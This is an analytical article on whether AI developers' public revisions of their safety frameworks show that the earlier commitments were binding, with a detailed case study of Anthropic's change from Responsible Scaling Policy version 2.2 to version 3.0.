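# Does Formally Revising an AI Safety Commitment Show That It Was Binding?

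## What safety frameworks promise and how they are changed

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer publishes how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models. These risks include help with building biological weapons, automated attacks on computer networks, and systems that escape their developer's control. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Twelve developers now have one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Developers have sometimes loosened their commitments when revising these policies. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally. People disagree about whether such a revision shows that the old promise had force or that it had none.

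Anthropic's safety framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual components of such frameworks: a process for finding and assessing risks, thresholds, safeguards, commitments to pause, and rules about who decides.

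### An if-then commitment, step by step

The typical promise in a safety framework is an if-then commitment that stated safeguards will be in place if a model reaches a stated capability. The capability threshold is the level of capability at which the commitment takes effect.

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example in which the "if" is a model that could coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The person in the example has a college education but no deep expertise, and has perhaps $50,000 and six months. A "substantial" chance might be anything above 10 per cent.

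If a model can do that, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such coaching. The developer must also store the model where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who has them can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model, or even keep it, until it can. In practice this probably means pausing development once there are signs that the threshold is close.

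An if-then commitment depends on knowing when its condition has been met. Nobody can run the decisive experiment, in which novices would try to build and release a real weapon. Developers therefore use easier tests, such as questions about chemistry and biology, and reason that a model that does badly on them could not replace an expert adviser. A good score is much less conclusive, because the tests are easier than the real task. Developers can allow for this by applying the safeguards early, when results suggest that the model is near the threshold.

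The wording of the thresholds also leaves room for judgement. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic set one threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and deploy such weapons. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance". *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reports the complaint that observers could reasonably disagree over a similar phrase in OpenAI's first framework.

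### From one policy to twelve

METR, then called ARC Evals, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic adopted its own that September. OpenAI followed in December with a text marked "Beta", and Google DeepMind in 2024. Governments then helped turn a few companies' practice into a general expectation. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and four more joined later. According to the UK government, the companies also committed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risks below their thresholds.

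METR's December 2025 survey covers the safety frameworks of twelve companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve have provisions for updating the document.

### The right to amend, and the escape clause

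There are legitimate reasons for that last figure. The Carnegie Endowment paper described work on if-then commitments as "experimenting and prototyping" and warned that many current tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived in a year or two. A policy about models that do not yet exist should be open to correction. Some developers also warned that a correction might remove a requirement. Microsoft acknowledged that scientific advances could make existing rules unnecessary, and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, wrote that it might raise its threshold.

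The table gives the procedures for amendment that METR quoted in December 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have since issued newer versions.

| Developer | Who proposes, reviews or approves a change | Timing and publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose; board approves, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Public text updated before a change takes effect; differences recorded in a changelog |
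| OpenAI (version 2) | Internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and recommends; standard decision process follows | Review at least once a year |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review | Update at least once a year |
| Magic | Board approves changes to thresholds, with input from outside advisers | No schedule in the quoted clause |
| G42 | Frontier AI Governance Board proposes; Executive Leadership Committee approves | External review once a year |
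| Microsoft | Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews | Discussion every six months; updates made public "where appropriate" |

The clauses that METR quotes from the other six developers name no approver. Where a clause names one, the company that made the promise still decides whether to change it. Magic must hear from outside advisers, and Anthropic must consult its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, but neither clause gives the people consulted a veto.

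An escape clause, by contrast, is part of the promise and sets out in advance when the developer may stop keeping the rest. It responds to the worry that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones press ahead, which could leave the world no safer. The term comes from the Carnegie Endowment paper, whose sample wording would release a developer once a rival not bound by the commitments came close to building more capable models.

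METR's first proposal, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), had a much stricter version, called "flexibility". Even if rivals had not adopted similar rules, a developer could invoke the clause only if it believed that the risks from their continued scaling (building ever more capable models) were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing those risks, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It could then continue its own scaling in some scenarios, while working with governments on limits that would bind every developer, itself included. It also had to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

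That final condition is unpleasant for a company to meet, but a developer that meets it can build the model and still keep to its framework. A developer that has no such clause, or does not want to make the admission, has to find another way out of its commitment.

### Five responses to an inconvenient commitment

Suppose that a developer has promised four weeks of outside testing before it releases any model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Its newest model crosses that line, a competitor is about to launch, and management would like to release in two weeks. The developer has five options:

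- It complies, and holds the model back until the outside testers have had their four weeks.
- It breaches the commitment, releasing the model after two weeks and leaving the text as it was.
- It reinterprets the commitment, releasing after two weeks and maintaining that tests of an earlier model always counted towards the four.
- It revises silently, posting a new version in which "four weeks" has become "a suitable period", with a changelog that mentions only a new chapter on cyberattacks.
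- It revises formally, publishing a new version and announcing that the testing period is now two weeks.

These options can be hard to tell apart in practice. Whether a company breaches its framework or reinterprets it, an outsider sees a model released early under an unchanged text, and can distinguish the two only by what the company claims. Vague wording makes that claim easier to defend. When Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, the highest score was 34 per cent and the median was 18. They concluded that vague commitments make it difficult to determine whether a company has kept its word.

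Silent and formal revision can happen in the same document. A company may announce a new version and explain its main change at length, but leave readers to discover smaller ones. For this reason, Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, applies the word "silent" to single changes rather than to whole versions. He counts a change as silent unless someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. A change can be silent without anyone having meant to hide it, and Zhu draws no conclusion about motive.

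### The forms that an account of a revision takes

Zhu sorted nineteen pairs of successive framework versions by what the developer itself published about each change, and found four kinds of account.

In five cases the developer published a redline, a marked-up text that shows every insertion and deletion. All five came from Anthropic, which did not publish one for the large revision that produced version 3.0 of its policy. A redline of the invented testing promise would show "four" struck out and "two" in its place. The reader still has to work out which of the many marks matter and whether they loosen or tighten the policy.

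Six revisions came with an itemised changelog, a list of individual changes. OpenAI's list for version 2 of its Preparedness Framework has twelve items. An entry such as "outside testing shortened from four weeks to two" would show readers exactly how that commitment changed, but they could not learn from the list about any change the drafters omitted.

Another four came with a narrative account, usually a prose announcement. These accounts are better suited to giving reasons than details. If a developer wrote that it had made its testing requirements more flexible, a reader would learn that the requirements had changed, but not that two weeks had been cut from them. In its account of version 3.0, for example, Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its unilateral commitments, and named types of changes without listing each one.

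The remaining four revisions, all by Elon Musk's company xAI, came with no account of what changed. To learn this, a reader must find the old version and compare it with the new one.

Without a changelog and reasons, as Stelling and colleagues point out, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation of a framework from a weakening. Zhu found that both changelogs and narratives leave many changes unidentified. California law and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers now call for a justification or a changelog when a framework changes. Anthropic had already gone further in version 2.2 of its policy, which promised to record "any differences" from the previous text. On a strict reading, revising that policy without recording the change would have breached it.

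### Cheap talk and decoupling

Long before safety frameworks existed, economists and sociologists had ways of describing promises that constrain nobody. Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make or go back on without penalty. In the standard model, from Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a well-informed sender passes such a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel showed that the message can still carry information when the two have similar interests, and that it carries less as their interests diverge.

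Decoupling means keeping a formal policy for outsiders to see while working independently of it. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that, to gain legitimacy, organisations adopt structures that others regard as proper, then keep those structures somewhat separate from daily work so that the two do not conflict. An organisation can spend a great deal on staff and paperwork for a decoupled policy that has little influence on what it does.

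## The argument from revision and the explanations that compete with it

A company that regarded its safety framework as cheap talk could stop following an inconvenient commitment and say nothing about it. Some companies have instead published a new version and taken the criticism that came with it. The argument from revision treats this as evidence that the old commitment had force:

1. A company can ignore an empty promise at no cost.
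2. Revising a promise in public costs something.
3. A company does not pay for what it could have for free.
4. The company revised its promise in public.
5. So the promise was not empty.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and premise 1 is close to a definition of an empty promise. Premises 2 and 3 are easier to doubt. The praise a company gets for a new version might outweigh the effort of writing it. A company is also made up of many people, some of whom revise documents because that is their job, and perhaps none of them has worked out how much a breach would harm the company.

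The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), came close to this argument after Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. He thanked the company for announcing in advance that it would not keep its promises, and he thought its record of treating broken commitments as serious had been very good for safety. But he concluded that the old policy had not strongly committed Anthropic to anything. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI companies, who took the revision as confirmation that he had been right to call the policy empty.

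### The cost of revising and the cost of the alternatives

Suppose a company wants to escape a commitment and compares three options. If it complies, it loses C, for example the revenue from delaying a launch. If it breaches the commitment, its expected loss is the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty, which might be a fine, a loss of trust, or the resignation of employees who believed in the policy. If it revises the commitment, it loses R, which includes staff time and the harm from bad press. The company picks the option with the smallest expected loss. The numbers below are illustrative and do not estimate any real company's losses.

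| Situation | Comply (C) | Breach | Revise (R) | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 0.3 × 60 = 18 | 10 | Revise |
| No penalty for breach | 100 | 0.3 × 0 = 0 | 10 | Breach |
| No penalty, and revising brings a net gain | 100 | 0 | −5 | Revise |
| Penalty a hundred times larger | 100 | 0.3 × 6,000 = 1,800 | 10 | Revise |
| Commitment that is cheap to keep | 8 | 18 | 10 | Comply |
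| Public punishes revision as harshly as breach | 100 | 18 | 60 | Breach |

The top two rows illustrate the argument from revision with numbers: the company revises the promise if breaking it would hurt the company, and otherwise ignores it. The third row shows an exception. If the company gains more than it loses by issuing a new version, it will revise even an empty promise, and premise 2 is false.

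When R is above zero, a revision does show that the company expected to lose more than R from a breach. This is only a lower bound. In the starting case the company would lose 18 from a breach, but an observer who knew only that it had lost 10 by revising could conclude only that a breach would lose it more than 10. A painful revision is therefore better evidence than an easy one. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy seems to have been fairly painful. Mowshowitz reports that almost all mainstream coverage described the company as abandoning or walking back its core safety promises. The company also got some credit for candour, including from Mowshowitz, but that seems very unlikely to have outweighed the bad coverage.

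In the same model, the option to revise limits how much anyone can rely on a safety framework, because a promise can never cost the company more than R, the cost of revising it. Making the penalty for breach a hundred times larger changes nothing in the fourth row, since the company can still revise at a cost of 10. The company will keep a commitment that costs 8, but it would keep one that costs 100 only if breach and revision each cost more than 100.

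R depends largely on how other people react. In the starting case, they forgive an open revision much more readily than a breach. If they punished both equally, a company that revised would certainly incur the penalty of 60, while a company that breached would have only a 30 per cent chance of incurring it. The company would then do better to breach and hope nobody noticed. Harsh criticism of open revisions can therefore encourage quiet breaches unless somebody is also watching for them.

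Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued for milder reactions to revisions. Karnofsky wrote the Carnegie Endowment paper on if-then commitments and later joined Anthropic, where he advocated the changes in version 3.0. He would like "some friction" when the company revises its policy, though somewhat less than there was for that update. He would also like critics to judge changes on their merits, without a strong presumption against loosening. In the model, this would lower R. Companies could then escape bad commitments more easily, as Karnofsky wants, but also good ones.

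The table leaves out reinterpretation and silent revision, which may be easier for a company than any option it lists. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that the early versions of the company's policy had "huge decision-critical ambiguities you could drive a truck through". A company with a policy that ambiguous could often claim that it had never made the promise at issue. If it revises openly instead, perhaps it expected critics to reject the new reading. Employees may also make the quieter options risky. One commenter under Karnofsky's post, discussing whether Anthropic might hide evidence of danger to avoid regulation, thought that "easily a dozen people" would quit and blow the whistle.

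### How far a revision should change an observer's mind

Companies can revise a commitment for several reasons, so a revision can only raise or lower the probability that the commitment was binding. How much it does so depends on how often companies revise binding commitments compared with empty ones.

Suppose that companies have made 100 inconvenient promises, of which 50 would be costly to breach and 50 are empty. If they revise 60 per cent of the costly promises and 20 per cent of the empty ones, they revise 30 costly promises and 10 empty ones. An observer who sees a revision should then be 75 per cent confident that the promise was costly to breach, up from 50 per cent beforehand. If companies instead revise half of the empty promises, they revise 25 of those along with the 30 costly ones, and the observer's confidence should rise only to about 55 per cent. These rates, like the costs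 above, are illustrations, not estimates.

The second figure may be closer to the truth for many new versions. OpenAI has promised to review its framework at least once a year, and Google DeepMind has promised to update its own at least as often. A company with such a schedule will probably issue new versions whatever it thinks of the contents. If it would do so 95 per cent of the time with a binding promise and 90 per cent of the time with an empty one, a new version should raise the observer's confidence that the promise was binding from 50 per cent to about 51. Loosening a particular commitment is more informative than issuing a new version, especially if the company could have left that commitment alone.

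A revision can even be evidence that a promise was not binding. The people who resist a revision tend to be those who took the commitment seriously, such as employees who built their work around it. If nobody took it seriously, it will be easy to strike out at the next review. Suppose that, for this reason, companies revise 80 per cent of their empty promises but only 60 per cent of their binding ones. An observer who thought a promise had a 50 per cent chance of being binding should lower that to about 43 per cent after seeing it revised.

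### Three senses of "binding"

Much of the disagreement arises because people use "binding" in at least three senses. The hypothetical promise of four weeks of outside testing can illustrate them.

- **Costly to breach:** if the company released a model after two weeks and people found out, it would suffer for it.
- **Shaped conduct:** because of the promise, the company hired testers and built four weeks into its schedule, which it would not otherwise have done.
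- **Held under pressure:** with a rival about to launch, the company still waited the four weeks.

The argument from revision bears directly only on whether breaking the promise would have hurt the company. If the company cut the testing period to two weeks just as the rival was preparing to launch, that is some evidence that it feared being accused of breaking the promise, and nearly conclusive evidence that the promise did not hold under pressure. The earlier arithmetic can show both effects. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a company loosens its promise even though it would have kept it under pressure, perhaps because the promise turned out to be badly designed, and a 50 per cent chance that any other company loosens its promise. An observer who initially saw a 50 per cent chance that this promise would hold under pressure should lower that to about 17 per cent after the revision.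 The same observer could reasonably raise the probability that breaking it would have hurt the company to 75 per cent.

Yudkowsky's remark is therefore compatible with the argument from revision. He was predicting what AI companies do when a safety promise becomes expensive. As far as he could recall, they had always reneged, except when Demis Hassabis turned down higher offers for DeepMind in order to sell it to Google with an ethics board. Even if companies usually break such promises, they may still be embarrassed to do so openly. Robert Long, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, thought the dispute over Anthropic's policy was partly about the meaning of the word "commitment". He added that anyone who had used the word should either have fought the change or now admit to having broken a commitment.

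A revision is poor evidence about whether a promise shaped a company's conduct, in either direction. To find out, one has to look at what the company did while the old text was in force. Complaints can help show this, as when Karnofsky criticized Anthropic's old policy for distorting its safety work on a daily basis, which implies that the policy affected what people did. Outside penalties may also matter less than one would expect. Karnofsky thinks safety frameworks have most of their impact through employees who take them seriously, and a company with such employees might follow its framework even if no outsider would notice a breach.

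The most common cynical explanation of a revision is preemptive cover, meaning that the company amended its commitment so that nobody could accuse it of breaking it. This explanation presupposes the conclusion of the argument from revision, though people usually offer it as a rebuttal, at least where "binding" means that a breach would harm the company. A company has no reason to protect itself against an accusation that wouldn't harm it. The company in the starting case, which pays 10 to avoid an expected loss of 18, is taking preemptive cover. The cynic can still fairly deny that the promise held under pressure, and can add that if the company gave up little to revise it, the harm it feared may have been small.

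### Four explanations and what each predicts

Preemptive cover has at least three rivals, which differ in how much they leave of the argument.

A company may revise its framework because of a legal duty. If the law requires developers to update their frameworks, they will do so whether or not the contents are empty, so the update is weak evidence of anything. If the law requires them to follow whatever they have published, it increases the penalty for breach and gives them a reason to remove promises they do not intend to keep. In the second case, the argument is correct that the promise was binding, but this may be because of the law and not because of anything the company intended when it wrote the promise.

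A company may revise a commitment because it learnt from experience that the commitment was a mistake, which is the usual official explanation. Anthropic (2026), in its announcement of version 3.0, wrote that more than two years with the policy had taught it a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. Karnofsky described the revision as "first and foremost" a matter of learning from design flaws. A sincere company might revise for this reason even if a breach would have gone unpunished, so the revision is weaker evidence that a breach would have been penalised. But this explanation also suggests that the company took the promise seriously enough to discover what was wrong with it.

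Finally, a company may revise for publicity. A new version gives it something to announce, and attractive new promises can draw attention away from the old ones. Of the four explanations, this one damages the argument most, because it makes R negative and means the company would have revised an empty promise just as readily.

Each explanation leads one to expect a different pattern.

| Explanation | Timing | Direction | Published reasons | Compliance before the change |
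|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preemptive cover | Before the company would otherwise be in breach, often close to a release | Loosens the requirement that is about to bite | General, with little about the model or release concerned | Followed the old text until the change |
| Legal duty | Near a statutory deadline | Adds what the law demands; may drop promises that go beyond it | Cite the law | No clear prediction for the time before the law applied |
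| Learning from experience | After a test, an incident or a period of use exposed a fault | Mixed | Name the fault in enough detail for others to check | Made a real attempt to follow the old text |
| Publicity | Near a summit, a funding round or bad news | Tightens, or appears to | Prominent, but silent about anything loosened | No clear prediction |

A revision in the week before a release suggests cover, but an early one does not rule it out, because a company with foresight would not wait that long. Karnofsky was asked why Anthropic had not kept its old commitments for as long as possible, in case the more ambitious safeguards worked out. One of his reasons was that a change at the last possible moment could send a much worse signal than "a principled revision", and he thought that moment might come relatively soon. He was defending the decision on its merits, but a company that cared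 only about its reputation would have the same reason to revise early.

The published reasons need similar caution, since the company writes them. Those for version 3.0 also fit more than one explanation. In the policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. The overall risk depends on several developers, whereas the previous version, in Anthropic's description, had "committed" the company to reducing the risk from its own models regardless of what the others did. That could be a lesson from experience, if the company had expected other developers or governments to follow its lead. It could equally be a reason for the company to protect itself, because a pause is so burdensome when competitors carry on. Separating the two explanations would require knowing whether the company would have accepted the same burden if its competitors had been bound as well, and a revision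 cannot show that.

The direction of a revision is easier to check, provided one compares the two texts rather than relying on the company's account, which may omit changes, as Zhu found. A revision that loosens only the requirement blocking the next model fits the cover explanation much better than the learning explanation. If the revision tightens some requirements in ways that place a real burden on the company, learning becomes more plausible and publicity somewhat less so.

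The record of compliance may be the most useful test, because a company cannot create one after the fact. If a company ignored its commitment for months before amending it, the amendment came too late to be preemptive, and the company can hardly claim to have learnt from following the rule. Publicity or a legal duty would then be a more likely reason for the amendment. But outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has complied. A company may also have complied only because no model had yet reached the capability threshold, in which case compliance required no sacrifice.

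More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A company might find a real fault in its policy, fix it before a release that would otherwise breach the policy, and use the announcement for publicity. The argument from revision depends on whether the company would still have revised the policy if breaching it had carried no penalty.

### "That's not how commitments work"

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in the discussion under Karnofsky's post that nobody has committed to pausing under a stated condition if they can change the commitment at any time. On this view, a revision cannot show that the promise was binding, whatever the company's motive, because a promise the company is free to revise does not bind it.

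Habryka was arguing with Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher. A critic had complained that the company's policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger had replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. After version 3.0 removed the commitment, Hubinger explained that he had been describing the policy's text and had not claimed that it would never change.

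Habryka answered with an analogy in which a LessWrong user worries that the site might pass private messages to third parties. Habryka points to the privacy policy, which commits the site never to do so. A week later he changes the privacy policy, which a sub-clause lets him do at any time, and sends the user's messages to strangers. When the user protests, he says he was only describing the policy as it stood. Habryka also pointed out that he and Hubinger had set up a prediction market on the subject, and that its terms made no exception for a change in the safety policy.

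The reply to Habryka is that Anthropic promised only to follow the text until it publicly changed it. The amendment clause quoted in *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* supports this, as it says that the company will update the public version before any change takes effect. Karnofsky noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and Habryka accepted that the text had said so. Thomas came closest to making this reply in full. He said that Anthropic had followed its published policies and would continue to, and that people should loudly criticise any failure to do so, but that it was unwise to read the policies as permanent promises. He admitted that much of the first version and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had presented the commitments as far more ironclad, and said that this reflected poor judgement.

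That admission matters because a promise's meaning depends partly on what the person making it lets others believe. Habryka said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. Outside analysts read the text similarly. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe the old policy as a commitment to pause if the company could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Another participant, aysja, had expected the company to adjust its safeguards as it learnt more, but not to remove the if-then commitments altogether. Karnofsky replied that other major projects he had worked on had changed almost beyond recognition, and that he would have expected the same of this one.

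Even under the narrower promise, a company may not quietly ignore the text, and people who rely on the text can expect to hear of a change before it takes effect. The warning's usefulness depends on what they can do with it. A LessWrong user who heard in time could delete the messages. Employees can resign and legislators can act, but someone who has already chosen a career because of the promise cannot get those years back. Aysja said that people had made such decisions. Karnofsky guessed that there was some truth in this but had seen few specifics. Anthropic's clause also sets no minimum notice period, so the company could publish a change and act on it the same day.

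Karnofsky had a different answer to people who asked what the point was of commitments that a company could revise at any time. He said that this description was not remotely accurate, because he had begun pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025 and the process had been long and laborious. An Anthropic spokesperson had earlier made a similar point to the publication Obsolete. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, the spokesperson rejected the phrase "can be updated at any time" and cited the company's defined process, which requires the board's approval. I.M.J. McInnis, a reader of Karnofsky's post, was not reassured. He thought Karnofsky had said only that the commitments were inconvenient to revise and ought to be less so.

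In terms of the model, Karnofsky and the spokesperson were saying that R is above zero. If they are right, the policy was more than cheap talk. But the year that version 3.0 took is an imperfect measure of R, since the company was also developing new risk reports and a safety roadmap that year. The cost of complying could also grow enormously as models become more valuable, while a year of drafting and meetings would cost about the same. Procedure alone is therefore least likely to protect a commitment when the most money is at stake.

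This is a particular problem for promises that companies make to influence their competitors. Another commenter compared the pause commitment to nuclear deterrence, which works only if the other side believes that a country would retaliate even when retaliation no longer did it any good. A promise to pause might have restrained other developers, but only if they believed that Anthropic would keep it even after it had become a bad idea to do so. A promise to follow the current text until further notice could not have had that effect.

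After version 3.0 came out, the participants disagreed about what to call its promises. When Thomas wrote that Anthropic was now "committed" to certain risk reports, Habryka objected to the word. Thomas offered "committed to under this policy", but Mowshowitz thought "intending" was more accurate. The choice matters because a company that merely intends to publish a report can drop the idea without telling anyone, whereas one committed under its policy must either publish the report or first amend the policy in public.

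## Anthropic drops its unilateral pause commitment, February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. It had previously promised to stop training and deploying more capable models if it could not make them safe enough, but now promises to delay only in certain situations, which depend on what its competitors are doing. The revision is unusually well documented because Holden Karnofsky, who led it, published a long account of how the old policy had affected the company.

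### What version 2.2 required

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect in May 2025. It described a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. The safeguards came in graded sets called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline for every model. ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights by criminals, terrorists and most other attackers without state backing. ASL-4 was meant to protect the weights against states, but Anthropic had not yet worked out most of its safeguards.

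Four capability thresholds determined which safeguards a model needed:

- If it could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, it needed ASL-3.
- If it could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state, Anthropic expected to require ASL-4.
- If it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic, it needed ASL-3 security and a written case that the company had reduced the risks from models pursuing the wrong goals to acceptable levels.
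- If it could dramatically speed up AI progress, it needed at least ASL-4 security.

Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless the company's tests could show that the model was far enough below it.

If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic could first try interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If those were inadequate, it had to withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It also had to monitor any new model in training, and pause training if that model became as capable as the one it could not yet secure. Anthropic thought the harshest steps would rarely be necessary, but it promised to prepare procedures for a pause and to run exercises.

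This procedure covered only ASL-3, which Anthropic put in place the same month. After that, only ASL-4 might still cause a pause, and for it the company had made only the general promise and agreed to specify the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. Anthropic did, however, explicitly require security against states for a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. It also wrote that it believed the required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning".

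An escape clause in a footnote said Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. Williams and Freund point out that the first version of the policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic broadened the clause in version 2.

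### What version 3.0 requires instead

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Models that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or better, whatever competitors do |
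| Security against theft by states | Required for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Models that could replace an entry-level researcher | ASL-3 security and a written case that the risks are acceptable | No threshold at this level |
| Safeguards not ready in time | Interim measures; failing those, withdraw the model, delete its weights or pause training | Delay in two scenarios that depend on competitors |
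| Competitors with weaker safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own if it admits the risk and presses for regulation | Anthropic may proceed without invoking an exception |
| Reporting | Summaries of tests and safeguards with each deployment | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Plans for stronger safeguards | ASL-4, largely undefined | Frontier Safety Roadmap, expressly non-binding |

The two scenarios for delay are in an appendix and concern only "highly capable" models. Anthropic's working test for such a model is whether it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

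In the first scenario, Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, has a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

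The situations between these two matter a great deal. Suppose that Anthropic and two rivals are all a few months from a highly capable model, and that one rival has poor safeguards. Anthropic would have no duty to delay, because it has no significant lead and not all of its competitors are careful. Version 2.2 would also have let Anthropic lower its safeguards in this case, but only under the footnote, which required the admission and the lobbying.

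Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start with a high level of safeguards and could lower it if competitors did not match it. It now starts with a lower level and raises it if competitors do the same, or if it has a clear lead. The difference is greatest when Anthropic does not know what its competitors are doing. The old policy kept the safeguards in place in that case, but the new one lets the company proceed, because both duties to delay require clear or strong evidence and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

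Karnofsky saw this appendix as a way to signal intentions, and thought its benefits and drawbacks were both fairly small. He believed a stricter rule, under which Anthropic would pause unless it had evidence that competitors were taking some precaution, could commit the company to a major sacrifice that nobody thought was a good idea.

The new Risk Reports cover every publicly deployed model, and internal models that pose significant additional risks. In each report Anthropic must assess the overall level of risk and explain why it thinks the benefits justify it. It must also acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' systems. If Anthropic relies heavily on the comparison with other companies to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. In other cases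 the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. If industry-wide risk is high and the comparison forms part of its case, Anthropic must also describe what it has done to encourage regulation. The duties in the old escape clause have therefore partly survived as contents of a regular report.

Outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their criticisms.

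The Frontier Safety Roadmap is Anthropic's public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is to keep central records of all the company's critical AI development and have AI systems search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or models. Anthropic calls the goals "not hard commitments". It promises to grade its own progress in public, and to "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot meet the goal.

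Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. It gave up promises about the future, so the revision is hard to judge by the company's conduct on the day it took effect. They also think that some of the analysis once required for models able to replace an entry-level researcher may reappear in the Risk Reports, although Anthropic no longer has to produce it. The policy's changelog is little help in finding such differences, because its entry for version 3.0 only describes the update as a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement.

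### Why Anthropic said it could not keep the old promise

In its announcement Anthropic gave three reasons, which together, it thought, made the old structure unworkable.

One problem was that capability thresholds were much blurrier than Anthropic had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company cannot argue strongly that the risk is either low or high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials finish. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act, but the evidence was too uncertain to make a strong case.

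It also blamed the political climate, which had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and said that the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. As an example, it cited the research organisation RAND, which grades the security of model weights and considers its highest level, SL5, "currently not possible".

That illustration proves less than it might appear to. SL5 is meant to stop theft by the most capable institutions in the world when it is a top priority for them. Williams and Freund equate the old ASL-4 security standard with SL4, one level lower, which is also roughly what Anthropic now recommends to the industry. The old policy warned that the most advanced models might need more than ASL-4, but ASL-4 was the standard it definitely required. The claim that this standard was impossible to meet rests mainly on the judgement of people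 at Anthropic. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights against state-backed programmes within about two years without pausing development, potentially for years, or prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 in a way that would make them easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Doing so would have let it escape the commitment less visibly, since it had never specified those levels in detail. Anthropic deserves some credit for dropping the promise openly when it could have kept it in name only.

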